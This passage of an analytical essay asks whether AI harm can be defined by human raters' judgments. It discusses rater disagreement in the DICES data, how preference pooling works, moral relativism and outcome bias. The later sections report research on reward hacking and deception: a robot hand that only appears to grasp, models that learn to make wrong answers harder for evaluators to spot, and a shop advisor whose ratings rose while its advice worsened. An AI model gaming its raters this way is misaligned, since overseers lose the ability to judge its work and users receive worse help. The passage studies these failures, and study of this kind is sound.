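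Anthropic therefore collected judgments about which response was more harmful. This has an advantage, since an irrelevant bad mood should affect a rater's judgments less than her feelings. But relying on judgments makes the criterion circular in the same way as the remorse definition. A rater who was unsure about a response would have to predict her own verdict, or that of her colleagues, who would have the same problem.

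The remorse definition implied that a poisoner could make his act innocent by taking a pill that prevented remorse. If ratings defined harm, a developer could likewise make its model's outputs harmless by hiring more tolerant raters. But replacing the raters would not make the spying instructions any safer for the girlfriend. The developer would also be tempted to hire such raters, because a model that refuses less is more useful to its customers.

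Ratings have a clear practical advantage over remorse because they come early. A rater can condemn the spying instructions before anyone has installed the app, whereas remorse always follows the act and can at best prevent the next one. But the rater sees only the text, so he may miss errors that would become obvious later. Ruth's remorse, by contrast, draws on facts about her promise that no stranger would know.

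In *Constitutional AI*, a model writes an answer and then criticizes it, which looks more like conscience than ratings do. But the method uses only the text of the criticism, so it would work the same way whether or not anything in the model resembled remorse. The standard the model applies also comes from a list that somebody else wrote.

### The case for ratings

Developers who rely on ratings can say that they never claimed to define harm. They needed a substitute they could use before releasing a model, because nobody has been able to provide a definition and philosophers have not agreed on a criterion of wrongness since Hume. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. For example, most people can recognise a cruel remark, but few could write a rule that identifies every cruel remark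 and no harmless ones.

The workers' ratings did agree to some extent with other people's judgements. Anthropic's researchers had written pairs of responses to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the reward model trained on the ratings picked the better one 86% of the time. Another team had reported an average human score of 75% on the same test. The reward model also gave lower scores to responses that people in a separate project had marked as harmful. Both results are better evidence than the model's ability to predict the workers' own choices, because neither depended only on those workers' opinions.

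Ratings are probably most trustworthy in extreme cases. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which people in eight countries all regarded support for mass murder as very harmful. A developer does not need a theory of harm to train a model on such cases. Written rules cannot fully replace raters' judgments, because even very long guidelines leave gaps that raters have to fill with their own sense of what is harmful.

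All this supports using ratings as a proxy, but a proxy is safe only while someone keeps checking it against what it is meant to measure. Anthropic did this when it noticed that its models scored well by refusing to answer, and OpenAI did it too late with GPT-4o. It also matters who does the checking. Bai and colleagues pointed out that private companies with a financial interest were making these decisions out of public view. They suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could collect the ratings. It would still have to decide whom to ask and how to combine their answers when they disagreed.

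## When raters disagree about what is harmful

Someone testing a chatbot proposed looking for the lynching tree, and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when he got back. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), 104 people in the United States judged this reply. Sixty-one called it unsafe, 35 safe, and the rest were unsure. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

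The rule that an output is harmful if and only if raters would judge it harmful leaves open whether an output is harmful when raters disagree. Such disagreement could not show up in Anthropic's 2022 data because only one worker judged each pair of responses.

### The DICES conversations

The lynching-tree conversation comes from DICES, a collection of safety ratings that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe in *DICES Dataset*. They took conversations in which people deliberately tried to make a chatbot misbehave, and asked a large and varied group to judge the chatbot's last reply in each. One part of DICES has 990 conversations, each rated by 60 to 70 people in India and the United States. The other has 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 people in the United States.

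Most rating tasks use only three to five people per conversation. Suppose 40% of a large pool of raters would call a certain reply unsafe and the rest would call it safe. A majority of three randomly chosen raters would call it unsafe 35% of the time, and a majority of five 32% of the time. With a hundred raters, this would happen less than 2% of the time, so DICES can show how divided people are about a particular reply.

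For the 350 conversations, the researchers aimed to recruit equal numbers of raters in twelve groups, which combined three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. They later excluded 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104. Each rater answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political controversy and breaches of policy. A single yes made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". Just over 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

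Combining answers this way makes occasional mistakes add up. If a rater wrongly answers yes to one question in fifty, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong yes in 16 answers is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. The rule also counts some harmless responses as "unsafe", since a chatbot that promotes a brand of shampoo breaks the policy without hurting anyone.

In-house experts, who write the guidelines for such raters, had also labelled the 350 conversations. Their labels differed from the raters' majority verdict in 34% of the conversations. The experts said unsafe and the majority said safe in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. Anyone who defines harm by people's reactions therefore has to choose between the two groups in about a third of the conversations. Aroyo and colleagues call the expert labels "gold", but say that so much disagreement among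 raters challenges the traditional idea of a gold label.

### How much a rater's background explains

Homan and colleagues suggest that Black raters were more sensitive to the mention of lynching because of generations of racial violence. This is plausible, but they picked the conversation as an illustration from a set of 350. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap of that size in roughly one conversation in fifty, or about seven of the 350.

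In an analysis of all 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, neither race nor gender clearly predicted the ratings on its own, but combinations of the two did. South Asian women were substantially more likely than White raters to give an answer other than "safe", while East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe. Age mattered too, but the paper is inconsistent about how. According to the text, older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but according to a graph's caption, "unsafe" ratings decrease with age.

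Later studies also find a lot of disagreement among raters and only a modest link to their backgrounds. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement of 0.24 among the DICES raters, on a scale similar to Fleiss's kappa, and calls the demographic signal weak.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, measured this link in eight datasets, including the Indian and American part of DICES. Their starting point was a simple model:

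> rating = overall average + strictness of the rater + severity of the item + everything else

On average, the raters' age, gender and (where recorded) ethnicity accounted for 5.25% of the variation in strictness. A rater's cultural zone, which they took from a map of countries based on the World Values Survey, accounted for 5.08%. In DICES the figures were 7.4% and 7.6%. Most of the variation in strictness therefore remains among raters with the same background.

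However, two groups could be equally strict on average and still condemn different things. Saakyan and colleagues therefore divided the map into four quadrants and looked for items that exactly one quadrant would probably call unsafe. One was an online comment asking how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would take to wise up. Among raters from countries that value self-expression, all five from traditional countries objected to it, but none of the eight from secular countries did. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items were like this. In DICES, 130 of the 990 items were, and 107 of those were unsafe only to the quadrant that includes India.

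The 10% figure depends on a lenient threshold. Suppose three of the four raters in one quadrant call an item unsafe, but only one of the four in another does. Saakyan and colleagues' formula gives a 66% probability that most people in the first quadrant would call it unsafe and most in the second would not. The item counted because they required only 50%. When they required 70%, the proportion of items that counted fell to about 3%.

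### Four reasons for the same split

A split of 61 to 35 does not show why people disagreed. Some may have been careless, understood the question differently, held different beliefs about the facts, or cared about different things. Only the last of these is clearly a moral disagreement.

To find careless raters, Aroyo and colleagues looked for people who gave every conversation the same label or took far less than the typical two minutes. Homan and colleagues also flagged raters who disagreed with the others unusually often, but inspected each person's answers before excluding anyone. Flagging frequent disagreement is risky because it could also catch conscientious raters with unusual values. A better test might be to show people the same conversation again a month later, since careless raters would probably contradict themselves more often than sincere dissenters. The two are hard to tell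 apart when there are very few raters. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) points out that when two raters outvote a third, the third may have misread the post.

Ambiguity is harder to notice because everyone involved may be working carefully. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) reanalysed DICES by finding a short set of rules that predicted each rater's verdicts and comparing these with rules that predicted the experts' labels. Some raters had misunderstood what they were supposed to judge, and marked conversations as unsafe because the *user* had said something vile, even if the chatbot had answered well. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without challenging the user, and the guidelines didn't make clear whether that was good enough.

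The word "harmful" also leaves open who might be harmed, so a rater asked only whether an image is harmful could be judging harm to themselves or to other people. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), raters scored AI-generated images from 0 to 4, once for how harmful they found the image themselves and once for how harmful other people would find it. *Just a strange pic* (2025) breaks down the answers to two such questions by ethnicity. For harm to themselves, Black raters gave an average of 1.09 and White raters 0.70. For harm to others, the averages were 1.23 and 1.04, a gap about half as large.

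Raters can sometimes sort out such confusions themselves. The raters for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, reviewed their own disagreements. They had initially given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and identified answers that could both be right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different but defensible readings of the comment.

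Factual beliefs are easy to mistake for values. In one DICES conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education tended to call this unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less tended to call it safe. Oesterling and colleagues present this as a difference in values, but the two groups may instead disagree about how often a cough is a sign of something serious, which is a factual question a doctor could answer.

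Disagreement among people who share the relevant knowledge is the best evidence of a real difference in values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examines how experts judged the safety of AI responses about mental health, and attributes their disagreements to different normative frameworks rather than demographic background. For example, one clinician might think a chatbot should always urge a suicidal user to call a crisis line, while another might put more weight on letting the user decide what to talk about.

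*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends retraining or filtering raters who make errors, and improving the instructions when they are the problem. But Oesterling and colleagues warn that the boundary between an unclear rule and a difference in values is often blurry. To tell raters whether changing the subject is good enough, a developer has to decide how firmly a chatbot should object to what its users say. The raters would then agree more, but only because the developer had answered the moral question for them.

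### One set of scores, two verdicts

Suppose the raters are all careful, understand the question and know the facts, but still disagree about two replies. Reply A contains a swear word, and reply B contains a joke about lynching. On a scale of harm from 0 to 10, 60% of raters give A a 2 and B a 1. The other 40% give A a 1 and B a 9.

By majority vote A is worse, because 60% of raters think so. The averages give the opposite verdict:

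> A: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6
>
> B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.2

A reward model like Anthropic's learns only which reply each rater picked as worse. Fitted to everyone's choices together, it would put A ahead by

> h_A − h_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

so it agrees with the majority. The raters and their opinions are the same in every calculation, and only the method of pooling differs. If harm is whatever the raters judge harmful, then the person who chose the method has decided which reply is more harmful.

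Neither method is obviously right. A majority vote leaves out how large a difference each rater sees between the replies, which is small for 60% of them and enormous for the other 40%. Averaging takes this into account, but it requires one person's 9 to mean the same as another's. It also rewards exaggeration, since a rater who thinks B deserves a 5 can pull the average further by reporting a 9.

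### What comparisons cannot recover

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove several general results about pooling of this kind. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not available to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following.

Their main theorem is that a reward model fitted in the usual way ranks outputs by their Borda count, a well-known voting rule, when data are unlimited and every pair of outputs is compared equally often. In a ranking by harm, an output's Borda count is the proportion of raters who would pick it as more harmful than another output, averaged over all the outputs in the pool.

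With only two outputs, this is the same as a majority vote. But suppose the developer adds a third reply, C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 60% of raters | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Score from 40% of raters | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Average score | 1.6 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Average share picking it as worse | 60% | 70% | 20% |

Sixty per cent of raters still think A is worse than B, and 60% think A is worse than C. But everyone thinks B is worse than C, which raises B's average share to (40% + 100%) / 2, or 70%. The fitted model now ranks B as the worst reply, about 0.3 ahead of A, although no rater has changed their mind. By the average scores, A is the least harmful. Whether A counts as more harmful than B therefore depends on which other replies the developer included in the pool.

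Borda count can also give raters a reason to lie. If the 60% wanted A to come out worst, they could claim that C was worse than B. B's share would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would rank worst with 60%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify conditions under which comparisons rank outputs in the same order as their average scores. Roughly, this happens when raters' scores are spread around the average in the same way for every output. The example does not meet this condition, because the two groups are 0.4 above and 0.6 below the average for A, but 3.2 below and 4.8 above it for B. The condition is reasonable if raters differ only because of random mistakes, but not if some outputs are much more divisive than others.

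When the condition fails, collecting more data may not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can recover the order of the averages in every case, however many comparisons it has. In the example, if the 40% had given B a score of 1.1 instead of 9, they would still have picked B as worse than A, so the comparisons between the two would be the same. But B's average would drop from 4.2 to 1.04, below A's.

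Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. A chatbot trained on everyone's choices learns to leave the grants out. This saves most users a little time, but some of the others may never find out that they could afford to go. Siththaranjan and colleagues also think it could be quite dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences, so they do not conclude that averages are always better.

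### Juries and distributions

A developer could decide in advance whose reactions should count, as courts do with juries. In jury learning, a method Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, a model predicts individual raters' judgments so that the developer can choose whose to include and how to combine them. If the developer picked twelve jurors at random to compare replies A and B, those who think B is worse would have a majority only about 16% of the time. If the developer reserved eight seats for people from communities that have suffered lynchings, the jury would probably judge B worse.

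Juries have the advantage that anyone can see whose reactions counted and object to the choice. But a jury's reactions cannot justify who sits on it, so the developer needs some other reason for reserving those eight seats. The obvious reason is that the joke is about violence against these people, which is already part of an explanation of why the joke might be wrong.

Predictions of jurors' verdicts may also be inaccurate. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether four language models could predict the verdicts of people in different cultural quadrants. On their only dataset that covered all four quadrants, the models did not consistently do better than a program that always answered "unsafe".

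Another possibility is to report the whole spread of judgments. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each response instead of one number. They used Anthropic's 2022 data, in which raters had judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but left out which standard applied to each comparison. An ordinary reward model trained on these data scored the harmful response above a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The best of the new models did so on 13% when the researchers used the low end of each response's estimated range as its score. It picked the more helpful answer to harmless questions 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

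These models learn only from comparisons, so the impossibility result applies to them too. They can detect that people disagree about reply B, but not whether the 40% think it is a disaster or only slightly worse than A. If a developer always judged outputs by the bad end of the range, a small group could veto anything it disliked, including criticism of a church.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers record which raters disagree about each item, and how sure they are, before deciding what the system should do. This seems sensible, because reducing the raters' judgments to a single label loses information about the minority. But a chatbot still has to give the user one reply, even when raters disagree.

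### Intention in ten societies

The DICES raters lived in only two countries, and they judged a chatbot's words rather than a person's conduct. People's judgments of conduct also vary, even on whether intent matters, which many Western philosophers and lawyers take for granted. Most of them would say that someone who takes another person's bag by mistake has done nothing wrong, or at least much less wrong than a thief.

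Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested how widely people share this view, using the same method in eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers, and in two Western societies, one urban and one rural. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* reports that the influence of intentions on moral judgment varied substantially, and that in some cases intentions made no difference. According to Medical Xpress (2016), every society took intentions and circumstances into account to some extent, but the two Western ones gave them more weight.

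Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* claims that the study has many serious weaknesses in its theory and method, but does not set them all out. The contrast between the societies may also be less sharp than it looks, because *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* notes that people everywhere judge some things only by what someone visibly did and what happened as a result. Perhaps the societies differ mainly in which acts they judge this way.

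Even if societies differed only in how much weight they give to intention, the difference would matter to a reaction-based criterion. In Bernard Williams's example, a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. A society that gave intention little weight might condemn him, while one that gave it a lot would pity him. If wrongness depends on the disapproval of people in general, we need to know which society's reactions count, or how to combine them.

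### Whether one side must be mistaken

One response, which Sidgwick held, is that wrongness does not depend on the judges, so if two of them contradict each other, at least one is mistaken. In *The Methods of Ethics* (Book III, chapter 11), he makes agreement with other competent judges one of the tests that an apparently self-evident principle has to pass. He argues that if someone's judgment conflicts with mine, and I have no more reason to suspect error in the other person's mind than in my own, I should become neutral, at least for the time being.

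Arithmetic supports him. Suppose an act is equally likely to be wrong or not wrong, and two judges disagree about it. If each judge is right 80% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the odds that the first is right and the second mistaken are 0.8 × 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.8, or one to one, so both answers remain equally likely. If the second judge is right only 60% of the time, the odds are 0.8 × 0.4 to 0.2 × 0.6, or about 2.7 to one in favour of the first.

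Sidgwick, in *Further on the criteria of truth and error*, says that when people disagree, most will often decide without hesitation that the other side is wrong. He thought a philosopher could do so only after proving independently that the other person was worse at seeing the truth, either in general or about this kind of question. Otherwise, the philosopher "must reasonably submit to a loss of confidence". Requiring independent proof prevents the philosopher from treating the disagreement itself as proof of the other person's incompetence.

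How much confidence a rater should lose therefore depends on why others disagree. A DICES rater who thinks the reply about the lynching tree is safe need not lose confidence because of someone who clicked "unsafe" on every conversation, or who was judging the user instead of the chatbot. But if those who disagree have read the conversation carefully and know more than he does about the history of lynching, he has an independent reason to think they are better judges of this reply than he is.

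Simply counting the raters on each side would be a mistake, because people who grew up in the same country are not independent judges. If the 96 raters who gave a definite answer were independent and each was right 60% of the time, a margin of 26 for "unsafe" would put the odds that the reply was unsafe at about 38,000 to one, and nobody should be that certain.

Sidgwick's advice allows a reformer to keep his view against the majority if he has an independent reason to distrust theirs. An opponent of slavery in Huck's Missouri would have found nearly everyone against him, and most of them would have been as intelligent as he was. But he could point out, without assuming that slavery was wrong, that his neighbours profited from it and had never asked the slaves what they thought. If a person has no such reason, it is hard to see what would entitle him to his confidence.

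### The relativist's answer

A relativist rejects Sidgwick's first step. On this view, an act is wrong only relative to the standards of some group, just as a gesture may be rude in one country and polite in another. If Indian raters call a reply harmful and American raters call it harmless, both can be right, because each verdict is about its own group's standards. Learning of the other's verdict therefore gives neither group a reason to lose confidence in its own.

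This answer is consistent, and it would explain why people still disagree in some cases when everyone has the facts. It also suits a company that sells a chatbot in many countries, since the company could adapt the chatbot to each country.

But the relativist has to say which group's standards apply to a given rater. A South Asian woman in Chicago belongs to at least four groups: South Asians, women, Americans and people of her age. Homan and colleagues found that some combinations of these predict people's verdicts better than race or gender alone. If the relativist uses narrower groups to reflect this, each group gets closer to a single person, and the theory becomes the one Sidgwick attacked, in which Anna and Ben each report their own feelings.

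Members of large groups also disagree with one another. Thirty per cent of the Black raters did not call the lynching-tree reply unsafe, and 36% of the White raters did. To find a single standard for either group, the relativist has to combine its members' verdicts, and a majority vote may again give a different answer from an average. The relativist also has to say that a dissenter is mistaken about what is wrong relative to his group simply because he is outnumbered, and that, by his neighbours' standards, Huck should have given Jim up.

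Some apparent cases of relativity arise only because the same thing affects people differently. Peanuts are harmful to some people and harmless to others, and everyone can agree on this without being a relativist. Similarly, the comment about the Catholic Church may upset devout readers and leave others unmoved. A secular rater can accept this without adopting the devout readers' standards. The two sides may still disagree about whether upsetting people in this way is wrong, and the relativist and Sidgwick give different answers on that question.

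### Where reactions divide

A defender of a reaction-based criterion could say instead that an output is harmful if the raters agree that it is, harmless if they agree that it is not, and neither if they are divided. Vallentyne accepts such gaps in his own account, and Firth's account has them too if ideal observers disagree. The defender then does not have to declare either side mistaken or divide people into groups.

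A criterion based on raters' reactions must specify how much agreement is enough. Requiring unanimity is too strict because people make mistakes. If each of 104 raters independently pressed the wrong button only 2% of the time, the probability that they would all agree about a completely clear case would be 0.98¹⁰⁴, or about 12%. A single mistake would make an obviously harmful output count as neither harmful nor harmless. A threshold of 90% would avoid this, but so would 80%, and an output that 85% of raters condemned would count as harmful only under the 80% threshold. The raters' reactions do not determine which threshold is correct.

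The proposal also treats all disagreements alike. If raters disagree about the tea because some know little about coughs, there may well be a fact about whether the advice is dangerous. It is more plausible that there is no fact when careful raters understand the question, know the same things and still disagree, as they do about replies A and B. But the developer has to decide whether the chatbot may send reply B, and if there is no fact about which reply is worse, he cannot tell the 40% who object to it that they are mistaken.

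## When raters cannot see what an output does

Raters can all agree and still be wrong if none of them can see what an output does. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp objects. People compared short video clips and picked the one in which the robot seemed to come closer to its goal, and training made the preferred movements more likely. The hand learned to stop between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be holding it. The raters saw the scene from one angle and could not tell how far away the object was.

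The hand succeeded by a reaction-based criterion, because the raters approved of it. OpenAI treated it as a failure and added thick white lines to the picture so that raters could judge depth. The problem was partial observation, which means that a judge sees only some of what is relevant to the judgment. This was an easy case, because anyone who looked from the side would have noticed that the hand was empty.

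In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked raters to choose between video clips lasting one or two seconds, judging only what they saw happen. Raters typically took three to five seconds to choose. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces in a robot's joints. The researchers removed this penalty because nobody can see a torque in a video. This made the task fairer to the raters, but the owner of a real robot would still care whether its motors wore out, and ratings of such videos could not train a robot to limit that wear.

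### Counting only the mistakes that raters notice

Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 questions about medicines. The first gives harmful advice in 20 answers, and raters notice 15 of these because its mistakes are obvious, such as a dose ten times too high. The second gives harmful advice in 30 answers, but raters notice only 5 because most of its mistakes involve drug combinations that few people without medical training would recognise as dangerous. Suppose also that raters never object to a harmless answer.

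| | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 20 | 30 |
| Harmful answers that raters notice | 15 | 5 |
| Share of harmful answers noticed | 75% | 17% |
| Harmful answers among those raters accept | 5 of 85 | 25 of 95 |

The second chatbot gives harmful advice 50% more often than the first, but it appears only a third as harmful when judged by raters' disapproval. Raters' approval is also weaker evidence that its answers are harmless. About 26% of the answers they accept from it are harmful, compared with 6% for the first.

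In general,

> disapproval rate = rate of harmful answers × share that raters notice

so there are two ways to reduce disapproval. Suppose one change to the first chatbot would halve its harmful answers to 10, and raters would still notice 75% of them. Disapproval would fall from 15 to 7.5. Another change would leave the chatbot with 20 harmful answers but make them harder to recognise, so that raters noticed only 30%. Disapproval would then fall to 6. Training that minimises disapproval would favour the second change, even if nobody wanted that result.

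Hiring more raters would not help if they all lacked the same knowledge, since a thousand people who have never heard of a drug interaction will all overlook it. Having a pharmacist check a sample of the answers that raters accepted would work better. If she checked 20 from each chatbot, she would find about one harmful answer from the first and five from the second, on average. But a developer who defined harm by the raters' disapproval would have no reason to have her check.

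### What training on a partial view rewards

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical model of a rater who compares two courses of action by an AI system but sees only part of each. She forms a belief about the rest, estimates how good each course of action was, and usually picks the one with the higher estimate. The standard training method treats her choices as if she had seen everything. If the same events always look the same to her, then with unlimited data this method favours whatever behaviour looks best to her on average.

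For any behaviour,

> apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

where the last two terms are the averages of the rater's errors in each direction. Suppose the best possible behaviour is worth 10 but looks like 8, because she cannot see some of the good it does. Training instead produces behaviour that looks like 9 and is worth 7. The apparent value has risen by 1 while the true value has fallen by 3, so the overestimate minus the underestimate must have risen by 4. The rater must therefore be overestimating more than before, underestimating less, or both.

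Lang and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best. They use the term "deceptive inflation" when the system looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more, though their definition does not require intent. They use "overjustification" when the rater underestimates the system less but the system does less good. Their example is a PhD student who has an hour a week with her supervisor. She could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next, but she uses the whole hour to explain, which leaves the supervisor better informed and the student worse off.

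The theorem does not establish how often the best-looking behaviour differs from the best behaviour, or how much worse it is when the two differ. A rater could also avoid the problem if she knew exactly how the system behaves in general and reasoned perfectly about the consequences. She could then judge its behaviour correctly without watching it, so she would hardly need to rate it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues had shown what goes wrong when a reward model lacks information about the raters. Problems also arise when raters lack information about the system, and Lang and colleagues find that even a perfect model of the rater's beliefs is sometimes not enough to correct for this. For example, suppose a rater sees the word "delivered" whether a parcel reached the customer or a neighbour, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Her choices are enough to infer that "delivered" is worth 5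 to her on average. But she might value both outcomes at 5, or value the first at 10 and the second at 0, and no number of further comparisons would distinguish these possibilities. If she values only delivery to the customer, a system trained to value both outcomes equally might leave every parcel with the neighbour.

In other cases the rater's choices contain enough information, and small errors in the model of her beliefs then cause only small errors in the result. Lang and colleagues ran four small tests with a simulated rater. The standard method never found the best behaviour. A method that took the rater's limited view into account found it in three of the tests, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck.

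### Wrong answers that became harder to recognise

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval has this effect on real people. They used two tasks whose right answers they could establish independently. In the first, a language model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second, a model wrote a short program to solve a problem, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it and write their own tests.

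For each task, the evaluators judged answers to 250 questions from models before and after training. They did not know which version had produced an answer, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct judgments. Wen and colleagues trained the reading models to score well with a reward model that predicted people's approval. They based one reward model on judgments from a similar reading task and another on the preferences of people who compare chatbots on a public website. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded those models when their programs passed two simple tests, like those the students tended to write.

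| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers they noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on judgments of a similar task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Reading, trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming, trained on two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved of them more. The last column covers only questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so changes in accuracy don't affect it. In the first reading experiment, evaluators made more mistakes after the models were trained than they would have made by guessing at random.

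The evaluators had not become less able or less careful. The programming students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for most evaluators (71% in the first experiment, 76% in the second and 90% in the third), so the results were not due to a few gullible people. The evidence from the programming experiment is weaker, because it had only ten evaluators and its result was barely significant.

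Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. These models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that rewarding approval caused the problem, rather than this kind of training in general.

The experiments used small models and short time limits, and raters judged whether answers were correct, not whether they were harmful. Raters with more time or expertise might do better. But many judgments of harm depend on judgments of fact, as with the drug interactions. A rater who wrongly thinks two drugs are safe together will probably think it is harmless to recommend the combination.

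Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, later found a similar gap between ratings and results when they trained a model to advise customers in an imaginary shop. A second language model played the customers and, straight after each conversation, supplied the satisfaction ratings used in training. As training went on, the ratings rose but the customers' purchases suited them less and less, until on average they would have done better to buy nothing.

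### Remorse for harm that nobody discovers

Remorse also depends on what a person can see. Suppose a plumber skips the final safety test on a boiler because he wants to get home. The boiler leaks a little carbon monoxide, and the family has headaches all winter and blames the damp. They move away in spring, and nobody finds out the cause. The plumber may feel a twinge about leaving early, but he cannot feel remorse for making a family ill, because he does not know that he did. Thinking it over would not help, because he could not learn about the headaches from anything he remembers.

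One could repair the remorse definition by asking what the first plumber would feel if he learned the consequences. This gives the right result for him. But a second plumber might do every test properly, then learn that a bird built a nest in the flue a week later and a tenant died. He might never forgive himself. His distress may only be agent-regret, but if, like the lorry driver, he comes to believe he was at fault, the repaired definition would count his careful work as wrong.

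A defender might say that the second plumber is still missing some information, and that he would stop blaming himself if he understood that nobody could have predicted the nest. That reply depends on whether people who know an outcome was unforeseeable can leave the outcome out of their judgment.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested this in five experiments. They asked people to judge decisions after learning how they had turned out. The people judging knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, so the outcome was no evidence of how good the decision was.

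In the first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case was about a 55-year-old man with chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died. Across all such pairs of cases, decisions were rated 0.7 points higher on average when they succeeded.

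The experimenters asked the last eight students whether they *should* have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no, but the outcome had affected their ratings. Four of the eight said they had not taken it into account, but all four had rated successful decisions higher.

Another experiment used gambles, where nobody could suspect the decision-maker of having secret medical knowledge. A man chooses between $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average if they read that he won, and −6.5 if they read that he lost. The result of a gamble he had declined also mattered. His decision to take the $200 was rated 15.1 if he would have lost the gamble, but only 9.3 if he would have won it.

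These participants had seen the same decision with both outcomes, which might have suggested that the outcome was relevant. In the fifth experiment, each participant therefore read about only one outcome. They imagined that another student had twice chosen a deck of cards for them both. Depending on the card drawn, each of them would win $20 or nothing. Of the 56 who read that the student had won, 18 became more willing to let the student choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 55 who read that the student had won nothing, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing.

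Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read one version. The outcome changed the ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect. The effect was still 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count, though that estimate is much less precise.

It is often reasonable to treat a bad outcome as evidence of carelessness. If a boiler kills someone and we know nothing else, we should suspect that the plumber was careless. Baron and Hershey accept this, and suggest that people may overextend a rule that usually works. It is a mistake to keep blaming the plumber after learning that he did every test.

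They did not test how people judge their own decisions, but they suggest that people may become smug after good luck and blame themselves after bad luck. If so, the second plumber could know that the nest was unforeseeable and still feel remorse. The evidence is indirect, since the participants were judging other people, and people judging themselves might also look for excuses.

### Giving raters tools and critiques

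The white lines that OpenAI added to the video gave raters a tool that solved that particular problem. The programming students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues could also use a tool, running each program, but they still noticed fewer wrong programs after the model was trained. This makes sense because the training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests, and the students mostly checked them with simple tests of their own. More thorough tests might have helped. The problems came with an average of 34 tests each, written by people who had no time limit. A tool is most useful when it gives raters a check that the model has not already been rewarded for passing.

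A developer can also have another AI model read each answer and point out possible mistakes. Raters don't have to trust this critique if it directs them to something they can check, such as a warning on a drug's leaflet. Wen and colleagues observe that most researchers have not tested AI assistance, including critiques, on subtle, misleading errors. Saunders and colleagues ran such a test in 2022.

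How good would a critic have to be to correct the ranking of the two medical chatbots? Suppose it exposes a share x of the harmful answers that raters miss, and raises no false alarms. Raters would then disapprove of

> First chatbot: 15 + 5x
>
> Second chatbot: 5 + 25x

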